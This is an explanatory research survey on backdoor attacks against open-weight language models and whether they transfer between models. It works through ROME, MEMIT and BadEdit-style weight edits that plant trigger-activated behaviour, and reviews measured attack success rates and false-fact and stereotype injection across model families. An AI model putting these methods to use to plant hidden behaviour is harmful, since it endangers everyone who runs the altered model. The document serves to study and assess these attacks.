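# Whether attacks that plant behaviour in open-weight language models work across different models

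## Planted behaviour in language models and what "transfer" means

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that stays hidden until the input contains a chosen cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers much as it did before. The planted behaviour can be anything from mislabelling a news article to running a command on the user's computer. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, can plant a backdoor, and many developers now publish their models' weights. It is hard to say how far an attack on one of these models carries over to another, partly because researchers use "transfer" to mean several different things.

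### Weights, layers and publication

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying vectors (lists of numbers that represent the tokens) by large tables of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and even a small modern model has hundreds of millions of them. Anyone who can change the weights can change the model without changing the software that runs it.

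Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in AI agents, describes how both parts add their output to the residual stream, a running vector that carries each token through the stack. After the last layer, the model converts this vector into scores for possible next tokens.

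The feed-forward part matters most for attacks that edit weights directly. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put its share at two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and wrote its operation, leaving out constant terms, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the incoming vector, and K and V are two tables of weights. The layer multiplies x by each row of K, called a "key", to get a score. The function f then sets negative scores to zero or close to it. The output is the sum of the rows of V, called "values", each weighted by its key's score. A key and its value together make one neuron. Many newer models multiply each score by a second one before adding up, but the principle is the same.

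Geva's team tested this reading on a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys, retrieved the text passages that scored highest on each, and asked annotators to look for patterns. The annotators found at least one for every key, such as passages about television shows or passages that ended in a range of times. In the upper layers, up to 3.5% of the values gave the top rank to the token that came next in the key's best-matching passage, against 0.0004% by chance. Like a backdoor, such a neuron responds to a pattern in the input by pushing the model towards some output. The analogy is loose, though, because a typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched that of no single neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the memory account as only "one interpretation"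 of what the layer does.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* defines an open-weight model as one whose published weights anyone can download, inspect, modify and run. The weights of an API-only model stay with the company that built it, and users send their inputs to an online service. Outside researchers can test an open-weight model in ways that such a service does not permit, but the developer gives up control of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists arbitrary modification, use without oversight and irreversible spread as the particular difficulties of open-weight models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, adds that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can bypass their built-in safeguards.

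Many users never run a model's original release. Zeng and colleagues point out that users often download a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a merge of several models from a public hub such as Hugging Face. Someone other than the original developer has handled each of these copies.

### Backdoors and triggers

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the trigger a "backdoor pattern" and note that some writers use "trojan" interchangeably with it. They add that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, or the planted behaviour would show up in everyday use and arouse suspicion.

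A trigger can be a single word, a topic, or a combination of words scattered through the prompt. In an agent (a model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results), the trigger can also come from outside the conversation, such as a server name in a tool's output. The planted behaviour also varies. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, covers false sentiment labels, slanted opinions on a topic, refusal of harmless requests, and compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

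*SoK* (2025), a survey of backdoor defences, names three ways to plant behaviour in a model: poisoning the training data, putting malicious code in the training software, and altering the weights directly. The first and last matter most here. Poisoning uses examples to teach the model to associate a trigger with the behaviour. Direct alteration, or model editing, applies a computed change to a few chosen weights without training the model.

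### The three measurements

A study of a backdoor has to report three things:

- the **attack success rate** (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker chose;
- the **false activation rate**, the share of inputs without the trigger on which it does so anyway;
- **ordinary performance**, how well the model still does its normal work.

Zeng and colleagues call false activation "leakage", and Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, call it the target-class false positive rate. Researchers usually measure ordinary performance by accuracy on unmodified test inputs. For models that write free text, they also use benchmark scores or the KL divergence, a statistical distance between the next-token probabilities before and after the edit. An attack that reaches a high success rate but ruins the model for everything else fails as a backdoor,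 because the victim will notice and discard the model.

In a hypothetical example, someone edits a model to plant a backdoor, then tests it on 1,000 inputs with the trigger and 1,000 without. The model misbehaves on 950 of the first set and 20 of the second. The backdoor looks well made, with a success rate of 95% and a false activation rate of 2%.

Suppose, however, that the unedited model already misbehaved on 900 of the same 1,000 triggered inputs. The edit then accounts for a net increase of only 50, and the other 900 reflect the model's original weaknesses. Or suppose that the edited model misbehaved on 900 of the ordinary inputs, rather than the 20 in the example. The edit may have had a large effect, but the trigger adds only five percentage points to it, and anyone using the model would notice the misbehaviour within minutes.

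Two subtractions are needed, then. Comparing triggered inputs before and after the edit gives the effect of the edit, and comparing triggered with untriggered inputs in the edited model gives the effect of the trigger. Neither can stand in for the other, as some of the jailbreaking results of Li and colleagues show. They fine-tuned two models, both from 2023, on poisoned data and measured how often each complied with harmful requests:

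| Model | Version | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | original | 10.53% | 15.79% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | poisoned | 9.09% | 90.91% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | original | 84.47% | 83.21% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | poisoned | 57.92% | 89.80% |

After poisoning, both models have success rates of about 90%, which is a rise of 75 points over the original model for Llama but less than 7 for Mistral. The similar rates in the last column therefore don't show that the attack transferred equally well to both models. Fine-tuning also made Mistral comply less often than the original when the trigger was absent, and this drop accounts for most of the 32-point difference that the trigger makes in the poisoned model.

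Mistral starts high partly because of how the test defines success. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), which builds on the same benchmark, counts any non-refusal as a success, and a model with weak safety training seldom refuses. On every task, a model with nothing planted in it will sometimes score a success. In image classification, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured how often a model trained on entirely clean labels misclassified triggered pictures as the attacker's class. The rate was 0.1% for trucks taken as deer but 6.1% for dogs taken as cats.

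Simple checks can separate an attack's effect from what the model would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues report the success rate before and after editing on identical inputs, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise runs the clean and altered models on the same triggered samples. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) excludes test inputs that already belong to the attacker's class. Without this exclusion, a test on news articles in four equal categories could count about a quarter of the inputs as successes before any edit. Not everyone takes such care, and *ELBA-Bench* (2025) criticises backdoor benchmarks for concentrating on the success rate and neglecting other measures.

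Even well-reported success rates are hard to compare across studies because the studies define success differently. Wang and colleagues count a success when the attacker's label gets the highest probability among a fixed set of labels. Zeng and colleagues count a success when the model's token predictions, checked against a recorded agent session, contain the attacker's complete command. In most of their tests, the agent does not act freely.

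Zeng and colleagues observed no false activations in 2,169 trigger-free sessions in one experiment. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14%, or roughly one session in 700. This limit applies only to sessions similar to those tested.

### Four meanings of transfer

If an attacker has planted a backdoor in model A, the attack might "transfer" to model B in four ways.

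In a *refitted method*, the attacker runs the same procedure again on B and computes B's new weights from B itself. The attacker must therefore have B's weights, be able to run the model and have some example inputs. When Zeng and colleagues write that their attack "generalizes", they mean that they selected neurons and computed new weights separately for three open-weight models from different developers. Earlier, in *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) had also computed a separate edit for each model. Such results show that the models share a weakness, but not that a single piece of tampering can be carried from one model to another.

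A *copied edit* would take the attacker less work, because the demanding part happens only once, on A. The attacker subtracts A's original weights from its altered ones and adds the difference to B, either unchanged or after some alignment between the two models. The attacker still needs a copy of B to write into but, in the simplest version, does not need to run or study it. The tables of weights must have matching shapes for the sum to make sense. The nearest established idea is the "task vector", a difference between two sets of weights that researchers add or subtract to compose behaviours. Zeng and colleagues mention it among related work.

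With *inheritance*, somebody other than the attacker makes B by fine-tuning, merging or compressing A, and the question is whether the planted behaviour survives. The attacker needs only to control A and get people to build on it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted after downstream users fine-tuned a model for their own purposes, and other research in which they persisted after additional safety training. Because a descendant starts from its parent's weights, the behaviour's survival in a descendant is weak evidence that it would transfer to independently trained models.

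In *data transfer*, B learns the behaviour from training examples or from the outputs of a teacher model it is trained to imitate. The attacker must control some of this material but doesn't need access to B's weights, and the models don't have to be related. *Double Backdoored* (2024), a study of code-generating models, reported success rates between 76% and 86% across the models tested, each of which was trained on data containing 81 poisoned examples (0.5% of the total). A model available only through an API can also acquire the behaviour if its provider trains on poisoned material.

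Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. A method that an attacker can refit to ten models may produce edits that do nothing when copied from one model to another. A backdoor that survives every fine-tuning of model A may have no way of reaching model B.

"Transfer" also has meanings that do not involve a second altered model. Zeng and colleagues say that their attack "transfers" because one edited model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced the planted command in 40% of triggered cases in an agent format absent from the fitting data. Other authors use the word when a backdoor fitted on one task or kind of text also works on another. Both findings concern how broadly a backdoor works within a single model. Vassilev and colleagues call a *prompt* transferable if an attacker finds it on one model and it also defeats the safeguards of another. Such an attack plants nothing and changes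 neither model's weights.

### The attacker

From here on, the attacker is someone who can alter a model file before the victim runs it. NIST calls this "model control", as opposed to the "query access" of an ordinary user. The attacker could be a stranger who downloads a clean model, changes it and uploads the result under an attractive description, or an employee of the developer with permission to write to the weights. Wang and colleagues state that they do not assume anyone can gain this access through a public interface.

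After releasing the file, the attacker has little power. Zeng and colleagues assume that the attacker has no control over the victim's agent software, system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to the model) or computer. The attacker does not even need to supply the trigger, because a phrase that will eventually come up in the victim's own work is just as effective. What the planted behaviour can then do depends on the permissions the victim has given the model.

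Data transfer fits this description only indirectly, because someone who poisons a training set or tampers with a teacher model changes the final file through the developer's own training run and may never see the resulting weights.

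## Why an editing method may carry over when a copied edit does not

Model editing began as a way to correct a model's facts without retraining it, and attacks that directly alter weights use the same mathematics. That mathematics gives a reason to expect an editing procedure to work on many models, even if each weight change it produces works on only one.

### Correcting a fact by changing weights

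Suppose a model gives Berlin as the capital of France, an error that *MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) mentions as one that editing could repair. Retraining a large model to correct one fact would be expensive and could damage other things it has learned. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) proposed a cheaper method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one table of weights in one feed-forward layer.

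ROME builds on the key-value account of these layers but uses the words differently. For Geva and colleagues, a key is a row of the layer's first table and belongs to one neuron. Meng and colleagues take the second table by itself, call it W, and treat it as the memory. Their key, k, is the whole list of neuron scores that enters W at some point in the text, and their value, v, is the vector that comes out:

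v = W k

On this reading a fact is a pattern across all the neurons of a layer.

To correct the French example, ROME runs the model on short texts that end in "France" and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. This average is the key. ROME then searches for a value, an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's own output at that token. The search penalises changes in how the model continues "France is a", so that the model still treats France as a country. ROME leaves the weights unchanged until the last step, when it modifies W so that the new key returns exactly the new value and the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

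When ROME was used to edit a single fact in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time. ROME works badly when repeated many times. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used it to insert 10,000 facts one after another into GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The edited model gave the new answer for only 21.0% of the facts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%. When they inserted the same facts as a batch with their own method, MEMIT, the figures were 96.7% and 26.6%.

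### The update formula

For one layer, MEMIT computes the change to W as

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where

- Δ is the table of numbers to add to W;
- K holds the keys of the new facts, one per column (it is not the table that Geva's formula calls K), and Kᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged;
- R, the residual, is the output still missing: if M holds the wanted values, one per column, then R = M − W K;
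- C summarises the keys that the layer receives from ordinary text, as the average of k kᵀ over a sample, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly to protect existing behaviour;
- the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse, which does the work of division.

The derivation is short. Assume that training left W as the best table, in the least-squares sense, for mapping a set of old keys K₀ to their old values M₀. Such a table satisfies

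W K₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ

The edited table W + Δ should do as well as possible on the old and new pairs together, which requires

(W + Δ)(K₀K₀ᵀ + K Kᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M Kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing C for K₀K₀ᵀ, leaves

Δ (C + K Kᵀ) = (M − W K) Kᵀ = R Kᵀ

and multiplying both sides by the inverse gives the formula. The old values have dropped out, which is convenient because nobody knows them. Nobody has a list of the old keys either, but the formula needs only their summary C, and running ordinary text through the model gives an estimate of that.

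The assumption about training is hard to defend, since training adjusts the whole network to predict text and does not train any one table to recall a list of pairs. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still lists it as a premise of MEMIT, but the formula does not depend on it. Gu and colleagues state the goal as giving the new keys their new values while changing the outputs for old keys as little as possible. Minimising the sum of those two errors gives the same answer, apart from an optional penalty on the size of Δ, whatever training did to W. So an edit can succeed even if critics of the key-value account are right that the layer is not really a memory.

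With a single new key k and a single residual r, the formula reduces to

Δ = r kᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + s), where s = kᵀC⁻¹k

The edit changes the output for an input with some other key u by r times kᵀC⁻¹u / (1 + s). The more an input's key resembles the edited key, the more the edit affects it, though C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text. ROME's version has s in the denominator where MEMIT has 1 + s, so ROME reaches its target exactly and MEMIT falls slightly short. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) treats the two methods as versions of one objective, in which ROME requires the new fact to be stored exactly and MEMIT minimises the error in storing it.

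MEMIT also spreads the change across several layers. Altering one layer shifts everything computed after it, so even within a single model, one edit can make previously measured keys out of date. MEMIT therefore measures the next layer's keys and residuals again after each alteration. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) keeps this step when it applies MEMIT to models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

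The same formula plants a backdoor if a trigger replaces the country and the attacker's chosen output replaces the capital. Li and colleagues built BadEdit on this substitution. A fact needs only one key, but they used several for each trigger because a trigger's internal representation varies with the text around it.

Every quantity in the formula comes from one particular model. The keys and C come from running it, the wanted values come from a search through it, and R contains its existing weights. The procedure can be repeated on other models, but the numbers it produces are specific to each one.

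### Two models with their coordinates swapped

The neurons in a layer have no natural order. Reordering the rows of the first table and the columns of the second to match makes the weights look different, but the layer still computes exactly the same function. The layers that Geva's team studied have 4,096 neurons each, and the number of possible orders has more than 13,000 digits. There is no reason to expect two separate training runs to arrive at the same order.

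An example with two neurons shows what this does to a copied edit. Suppose that in model A the trigger input has the key (1,0), an ordinary input has the key (0,1), and W has the rows (2,0) and (0,3). The layer then returns (2,0) for the trigger and (0,3) for the ordinary input. An editor wants to add (0,1) to the output for the trigger and leave the other output unchanged. If C treats both directions alike, ROME's edit is the matrix with rows (0,0) and (1,0). This matrix gives (0,1) when multiplied by the trigger's key and (0,0) when multiplied by the ordinary key.

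Model B computes the same function as A, but with its two neurons in the opposite order. The trigger now has the key (0,1), the ordinary input has the key (1,0), and W has the rows (0,2) and (3,0). Adding A's edit to B does nothing on the trigger, because the edit multiplied by (0,1) is (0,0), and it adds (0,1) to the output for the ordinary input. The editor can fix this by refitting, which means measuring the trigger's key in B, (0,1), and computing a new edit with rows (0,0) and (0,1).

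| | Output for the trigger | Output for the ordinary input |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, unedited | (2,0) | (0,3) |
| A with its own edit | (2,1) | (0,3) |
| B with A's edit copied in | (2,0) | (0,4) |
| B with a refitted edit | (2,1) | (0,3) |

MEMIT's formula gives the same two edits scaled down, so the pattern doesn't depend on which method the editor uses.

The example exaggerates how much a misplaced edit does, because with only two neurons it is bound to affect some input. With thousands, a key from model A will probably not closely resemble any key in model B, so the copied edit should do little to any input. Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, report a result consistent with this in image classifiers. They took two models of the same design, trained on different image collections, and added weight changes fitted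 on one to the other. Average accuracy on eight tasks was 51.48% with the copied changes and 51.81% without them, although fitting an alignment between the two models first recovered most of the benefit. The changes were to attention weights in vision models, so the result supports the general argument about coordinates more than any specific claim about feed-forward edits in language models.

Outputs have the same problem as keys, because the coordinates of the residual stream can also come in any order, as long as every table that reads or writes them uses the same one. Even if A's edit responded to the right input in B, the vector it added might mean something else there. Between many pairs of models, an edit can't be copied directly at all, because their tables differ in shape or number. A fine-tuned copy of A starts from A's weights, and so from A's ordering. This argument is therefore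 no reason to expect a copied edit to fail there, at least until further training has moved the keys a long way.

### What refitting needs from a model

Refitting an edit to each model requires much less similarity between the models than copying it does. It requires a linear table somewhere in the computation, access to the vectors that enter it, and keys that differ between the inputs whose outputs should change and those whose outputs should stay the same.

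Linear tables are everywhere in these models. The second set of scores in many newer feed-forward layers, known as gating, looks at first like an obstacle to a method developed on older designs. As Gu and colleagues write it, though, gating changes only how the key comes about:

k = (W_up u) ⊙ σ(W_gate u), and v = W_down k

Here u is the vector that enters the layer, σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The last step is still one table multiplied by one key, so the update formula applies as before. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) tried ROME on Mamba, which is not a transformer, by applying it to several of the model's linear tables in turn. The paper's justification was that any linear map can serve as an associative memory.

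Models are more likely to meet the requirement of distinguishable keys if they learn similar features. That seems likely for simple features, since models trained on much the same text have to draw many of the same distinctions to predict it. In the one model they examined, Geva and colleagues found that neurons in the lower layers responded mostly to surface patterns, such as a particular last word, and neurons in the upper layers more to topics. If another model had similar neurons in a different order, a copied edit would fail, but an edit refitted to that model could still use those neurons.

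Refitting has a hard limit, for which Yao (2026), in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, gives an exact expression. Put the keys of all the test inputs into a matrix, one per row, with a column of ones added, and call it Φ. Let Y hold the outputs that the editor wants, and let Π be the projection onto everything that linear combinations of Φ's columns can produce. If the earlier layers stay as they are, the smallest squared error that any edit at this layer can reach is

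‖(I − Π) Y‖²

where I is the identity matrix. No linear edit can produce the part of Y that lies outside the projection. In the simplest case, a triggered and an untriggered input have identical keys, and the editor wants to add (0,1) to the output for one and nothing for the other. The best available compromise adds (0,½) to both. The expression drops to zero when there are no more test inputs than columns in Φ and no row is a combination of the others, which is the usual situation when someone fits an edit to a handful of examples. Success on the fitting examples therefore says little. How the edit behaves on new text depends on whether the model keeps triggered and ordinary inputs apart in general, a question of separability on which Zeng and colleagues offer a theorem.

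### Differences in architecture and training

Mixture-of-experts models are the strongest case against an editing method carrying over easily. Each of their feed-forward layers contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of 128 experts per token. Each expert has its own table and its own keys, and the layer's output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts. An edit to one expert has no effect when the router sends the trigger to other experts. Even when the router picks the edited expert, the other chosen experts may dilute the edit.

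Editing all the experts together requires inverting a much larger matrix. With 128 experts, the matrix is 128 times as wide as for one, and because the arithmetic grows with the cube of the width, inverting it takes about two million times as much. Gu and colleagues also point to a problem they call routing shift. An edit in one layer changes what the routers in later layers receive, and these may then pick different experts, even for inputs unrelated to the edit.

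Routing similarity is the number of experts chosen both before and after an edit, divided by the number chosen at either time. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) reports this measure after 1,000 factual edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B. On facts that the edits were supposed to leave unchanged, ordinary fine-tuning left a similarity of 25% to 31%, depending on the layer's depth. At 25%, only about three of a token's eight experts are still the same. MoEEdit, which restricts each expert's change to directions that the protected inputs do not use, kept similarity between 87% and 90%. Least-squares editing therefore carries over to mixture-of-experts models only after substantial redesign, and an attacker who ran a procedure for ordinary models unchanged would have reason to expect problems.

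Linear attention is a narrower obstacle. It uses a running summary instead of comparing every token with every earlier one, which changes how information about a trigger reaches the position where an edit acts. Models that combine it with standard attention still have linear weight matrices to edit, and the experiment on Mamba suggests that editing methods can be adapted. However, some edits change parameters that another model may lack. In Qwen3.5 models, Yao adjusts a bias that sets the time step of the linear-attention part, and ordinary attention has no such parameter.

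Post-training, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model, changes the weights, so earlier measurements go out of date, but it may not change the model's overall organisation much. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. Most of these versions recalled facts in much the same way as the originals, though one with 7 billion parameters gave inconsistent results. The prompts asked for a single fact and needed only short completions, whereas a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens between reading a trigger and acting. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an edit's influence would last that long.

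### Whether the location of a fact matters

Meng's team used causal tracing to choose where to edit. They ran a factual prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the subject's name so that the model tended to get the answer wrong. They then repeated the noisy run with one internal vector restored to its value from the normal run and measured how much the answer's probability recovered. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, restoring the output of feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about the subject, so they chose one of those layers to edit.

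If recall happens in different places in different models, a method that always edits the same place might not carry over. Choe and colleagues applied tracing to 17 models and found such variation. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT and Llama models, but early attention layers stood out in Qwen models, so they suggest editing attention instead in Qwen models. The evidence is mixed. In a small Qwen model, disabling the attention layers with the most concentrated effect reduced the traced effect by only 8%, while disabling the corresponding feed-forward layers reduced it by 84%. A different test, which blocked each part's output completely, again pointed to early attention in Qwen models, and one Llama model behaved the same way. All three experiments measured recall without editing any model.

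Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found evidence against choosing where to edit a model by first locating where a fact is stored. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to overwrite each one at various layers. If facts had to be rewritten where they are stored, edits would work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's default layer and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

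ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for other editing methods and for variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest positive relationship came from an artificial task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible.

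An edit can work in a layer where the fact is not stored. Hase and colleagues suggest that this is because each layer adds to the same running vector, so a strong enough contribution from one layer can override what several others have added. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. The ROME paper had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, so the criticism applies to tracing as a guide to editing, not to the editing itself. Their explanation also means that a backdoor procedure working on three models does not show that the three store anything in the same place.

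Their study covers two models from before 2023, neither larger than 6 billion parameters, and short English prompts about facts. Planted behaviour that depends on a topic or runs over many steps could be more sensitive to location.

The key-value account fits the lower layers less well. In the first ten of the sixteen layers that Geva and colleagues studied, the token that a neuron's value promoted almost never matched the token that followed its key's best example. They thought that lower layers might represent information in a different form, which their method of reading the values could not decode. Whether or not they were right, the idea that a neuron recognises a pattern and supplies the next word describes only part of the network, but the least-squares edit does not rely on that idea.

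### What the competing accounts predict

If the memory account is literally true, a model stores an association at a particular site, and an edit works by rewriting it there. An attacker would have to find the site again in every model, edits elsewhere would fail, and Qwen models should resist feed-forward edits more than Llama models do. If an edit is only a regression on the keys a layer receives, refitting should work at many layers and in most model families, but fail where triggered and ordinary inputs have similar keys. The results on GPT-J favour the regression account. The question is still open for Qwen, and settling it would require editing its attention and feed-forward layers in turn, with the same target behaviour and test inputs.

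Both accounts imply that copying an edit between separately trained models, without first aligning their internal representations, should barely change the attack success rate. Copying an edit into a fine-tuned descendant of the original model should work much better, but less well as further training moves the descendant's keys away from the parent's. If a copied edit worked reliably between unrelated models without any alignment, that would be strong evidence against the argument from coordinates.

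For mixture-of-experts models, the routing problem implies that an edit designed for ordinary models will either miss many triggered inputs or disturb unrelated ones, and that one designed around the router will do better. The disturbance may lower ordinary performance without causing false activations, because an input sent to the wrong experts may just get a worse answer.

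## Experiments that refit one editing method to several models

Most of the evidence that weight-editing attacks work on different models comes from studies that refit one procedure to several models. The first studies reported success rates close to 100% in almost every test. Later ones set harder targets or scored the answers more strictly, and found procedures that succeed on one model but fail on another, sometimes within the same family.

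### Labels, facts and short answers

Li and colleagues presented BadEdit in 2024 as the first attack to treat planting a backdoor as a model-editing problem. They fitted each backdoor with 15 example inputs and tried four targets: calling any film review negative, filing any news article under sport, giving the same mother tongue for any person, and expressing a negative opinion on any topic. The main experiments used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and an appendix added Falcon-7B and two Llama 2 models. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

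| Model | Film reviews | News topics | Mother tongue | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 100.0 | 99.95 | 99.84 | 96.40 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.97 | 96.92 |
| Falcon-7B | 100.0 | 98.38 | 97.80 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 97.55 | 98.86 | 91.59 | 100.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.69 | 96.33 | 96.80 | 97.67 |

Before the edit, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J gave the attacker's answer on less than 0.1% of triggered inputs in the first three tasks and 5–7% in the opinion task, so the edits account for almost all of the effect. The appendix gives no such baseline for the other three models. It also contains the lowest figure, 91.59%, although the paper sums up its results as more than 95% on all five models.

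The edits did little damage to ordinary performance. On the appendix models, accuracy without the trigger fell by at most 3.2%. Some of the tests were weak tests of damage, though. Without examples in the prompt, the unedited GPT-2 XL classified only 57.8% of film reviews correctly, when guessing would get about half right, so the edit had little skill to damage. In a better test, with labelled examples in the prompt, the edit lowered accuracy only from 86.12% to 86.08%. The closest measure to a false activation rate is the share of untriggered opinions whose sentiment changed, which stayed below 2% on all five models.

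The models differed in some ways despite their near-perfect success rates. When Li and colleagues reworded the prompt for the news task, success fell by less than one percentage point on GPT-2 XL but by 18 points on GPT-J. When they changed the word for the target topic, it fell by 4 points on GPT-2 XL and 27 on GPT-J. The edit also seemed to need more examples on larger models. With 5 to 11 examples, it did considerably better on GPT-2 XL than on Llama-2-13B, but these two models differ in family as well as size.

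Tuning also affected the results. On GPT-2 XL, four of the eight triggers tested failed completely on the mother-tongue task under one setting and succeeded 86% to 100% of the time under another. The choice of layer mattered less, since edits across a wide range of middle layers worked almost every time. This layer result fits the regression account of editing better than the memory account.

BadEdit's best-known figure, about two minutes to plant a backdoor, is for GPT-2 XL. GPT-J took a little over six minutes. For both models, Li and colleagues used summary statistics of ordinary text (the C of the update formula) that Meng's team had already computed. Someone attacking a new model would have to collect these first.

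BadEdit's advantage over fine-tuning was that it needed little data. With a full training set, half of it poisoned, three fine-tuning attacks reached success rates of nearly 99% or more on both main models. With only 15 examples, the simplest of the three had success rates of 74% on GPT-2 XL and 95% on GPT-J in the film-review task, but 31% and 0% in the news task, so which model was more vulnerable depended on the task. The effects of poisoned fine-tuning also varied across models in the BackdoorLLM benchmark, so such variation is not unique to weight editing.

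*MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) targeted longer outputs. The edited model completes the user's task and includes the attacker's text in the answer. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B-chat on five tasks, from sentiment labelling to news summarisation. Editing with five examples was enough for success rates between 94% and 100% when the prompt contained no worked examples, and the false activation rate never exceeded 1.4%. Editing with more examples sometimes lowered the success rate. On a factual question-answering task, it fell from 94% with 5 examples to 63% with 30.

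There is much less evidence for a second model. Qiu and colleagues tried two of the five tasks on Baichuan2-7B-chat, from the Chinese company Baichuan, and reported one configuration for each. The attack succeeded 99.77% of the time on film reviews and 83.08% on facts, with false activation below 0.5%. Llama lost very little accuracy on ordinary film reviews, but Baichuan's seems to have dropped from about 90% to about 71%, which a user might well notice. They attribute the narrower test to differences in data and settings between tasks, and add that adjusting the data and the trigger words could improve the results.

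MEGen's scoring could also overstate the attack's success. Qiu and colleagues searched each answer for the planted content, had GPT-4 check the answers that failed the search, and then read the remaining failures themselves. Because the later checks covered only failures, they could add successes but not remove false ones.

### False facts without a trigger

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, edited single false statements into models, for instance that vaccines contain microchips. These edits can do harm but are not backdoors, because the false answer appears whenever a user raises the subject, without any trigger. They are still useful evidence on portability because the researchers tested the same methods on five models and recorded how each one answered before the edit.

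Two of the methods, ROME and fine-tuning restricted to one layer, change the model's weights. A third puts the false statement in the prompt instead, so its scores, which are often the highest, do not measure the effect of weight editing. The table shows how many percentage points each weight-changing method added to the share of direct questions that the model answered with the false statement. "Specialist" statements use rare technical terms from fields such as biology and geology.

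| Model | ROME, everyday | Fine-tuning, everyday | ROME, specialist | Fine-tuning, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 89 | 87 | 50 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 84 | 28 | 82 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 70 | 33 | 58 | 16 |
| Alpaca-7B | 40 | 73 | 53 | 68 |
| Vicuna-7B | 73 | 69 | 79 | 59 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that models differ in their robustness to the same editing attack. Their figures support this, but also show that a model can be robust to one method and vulnerable to another. On everyday statements, ROME worked less well on Alpaca than on any other model, yet fine-tuning worked well on it. The two Mistral models showed the reverse pattern. Model family explains little of this, because Alpaca and Vicuna both descend from Llama models and ROME's results on them differ by 33 points. Specialist statements were generally harder to plant than everyday ones, but ROME planted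 them more easily in both Alpaca and Vicuna.

The study also planted stereotypes. After ROME had edited in a gender stereotype, all five models gave the biased answer 88% to 96% of the time, but the size of the increase depended on how often each model had given that answer before. Alpaca started at 76% and Mistral v0.1 at 12%, so the edit added 20 points to Alpaca and 76 to Mistral. The scores move in steps of four points, which suggests that there were only about 25 test questions and that small differences between models are not meaningful.

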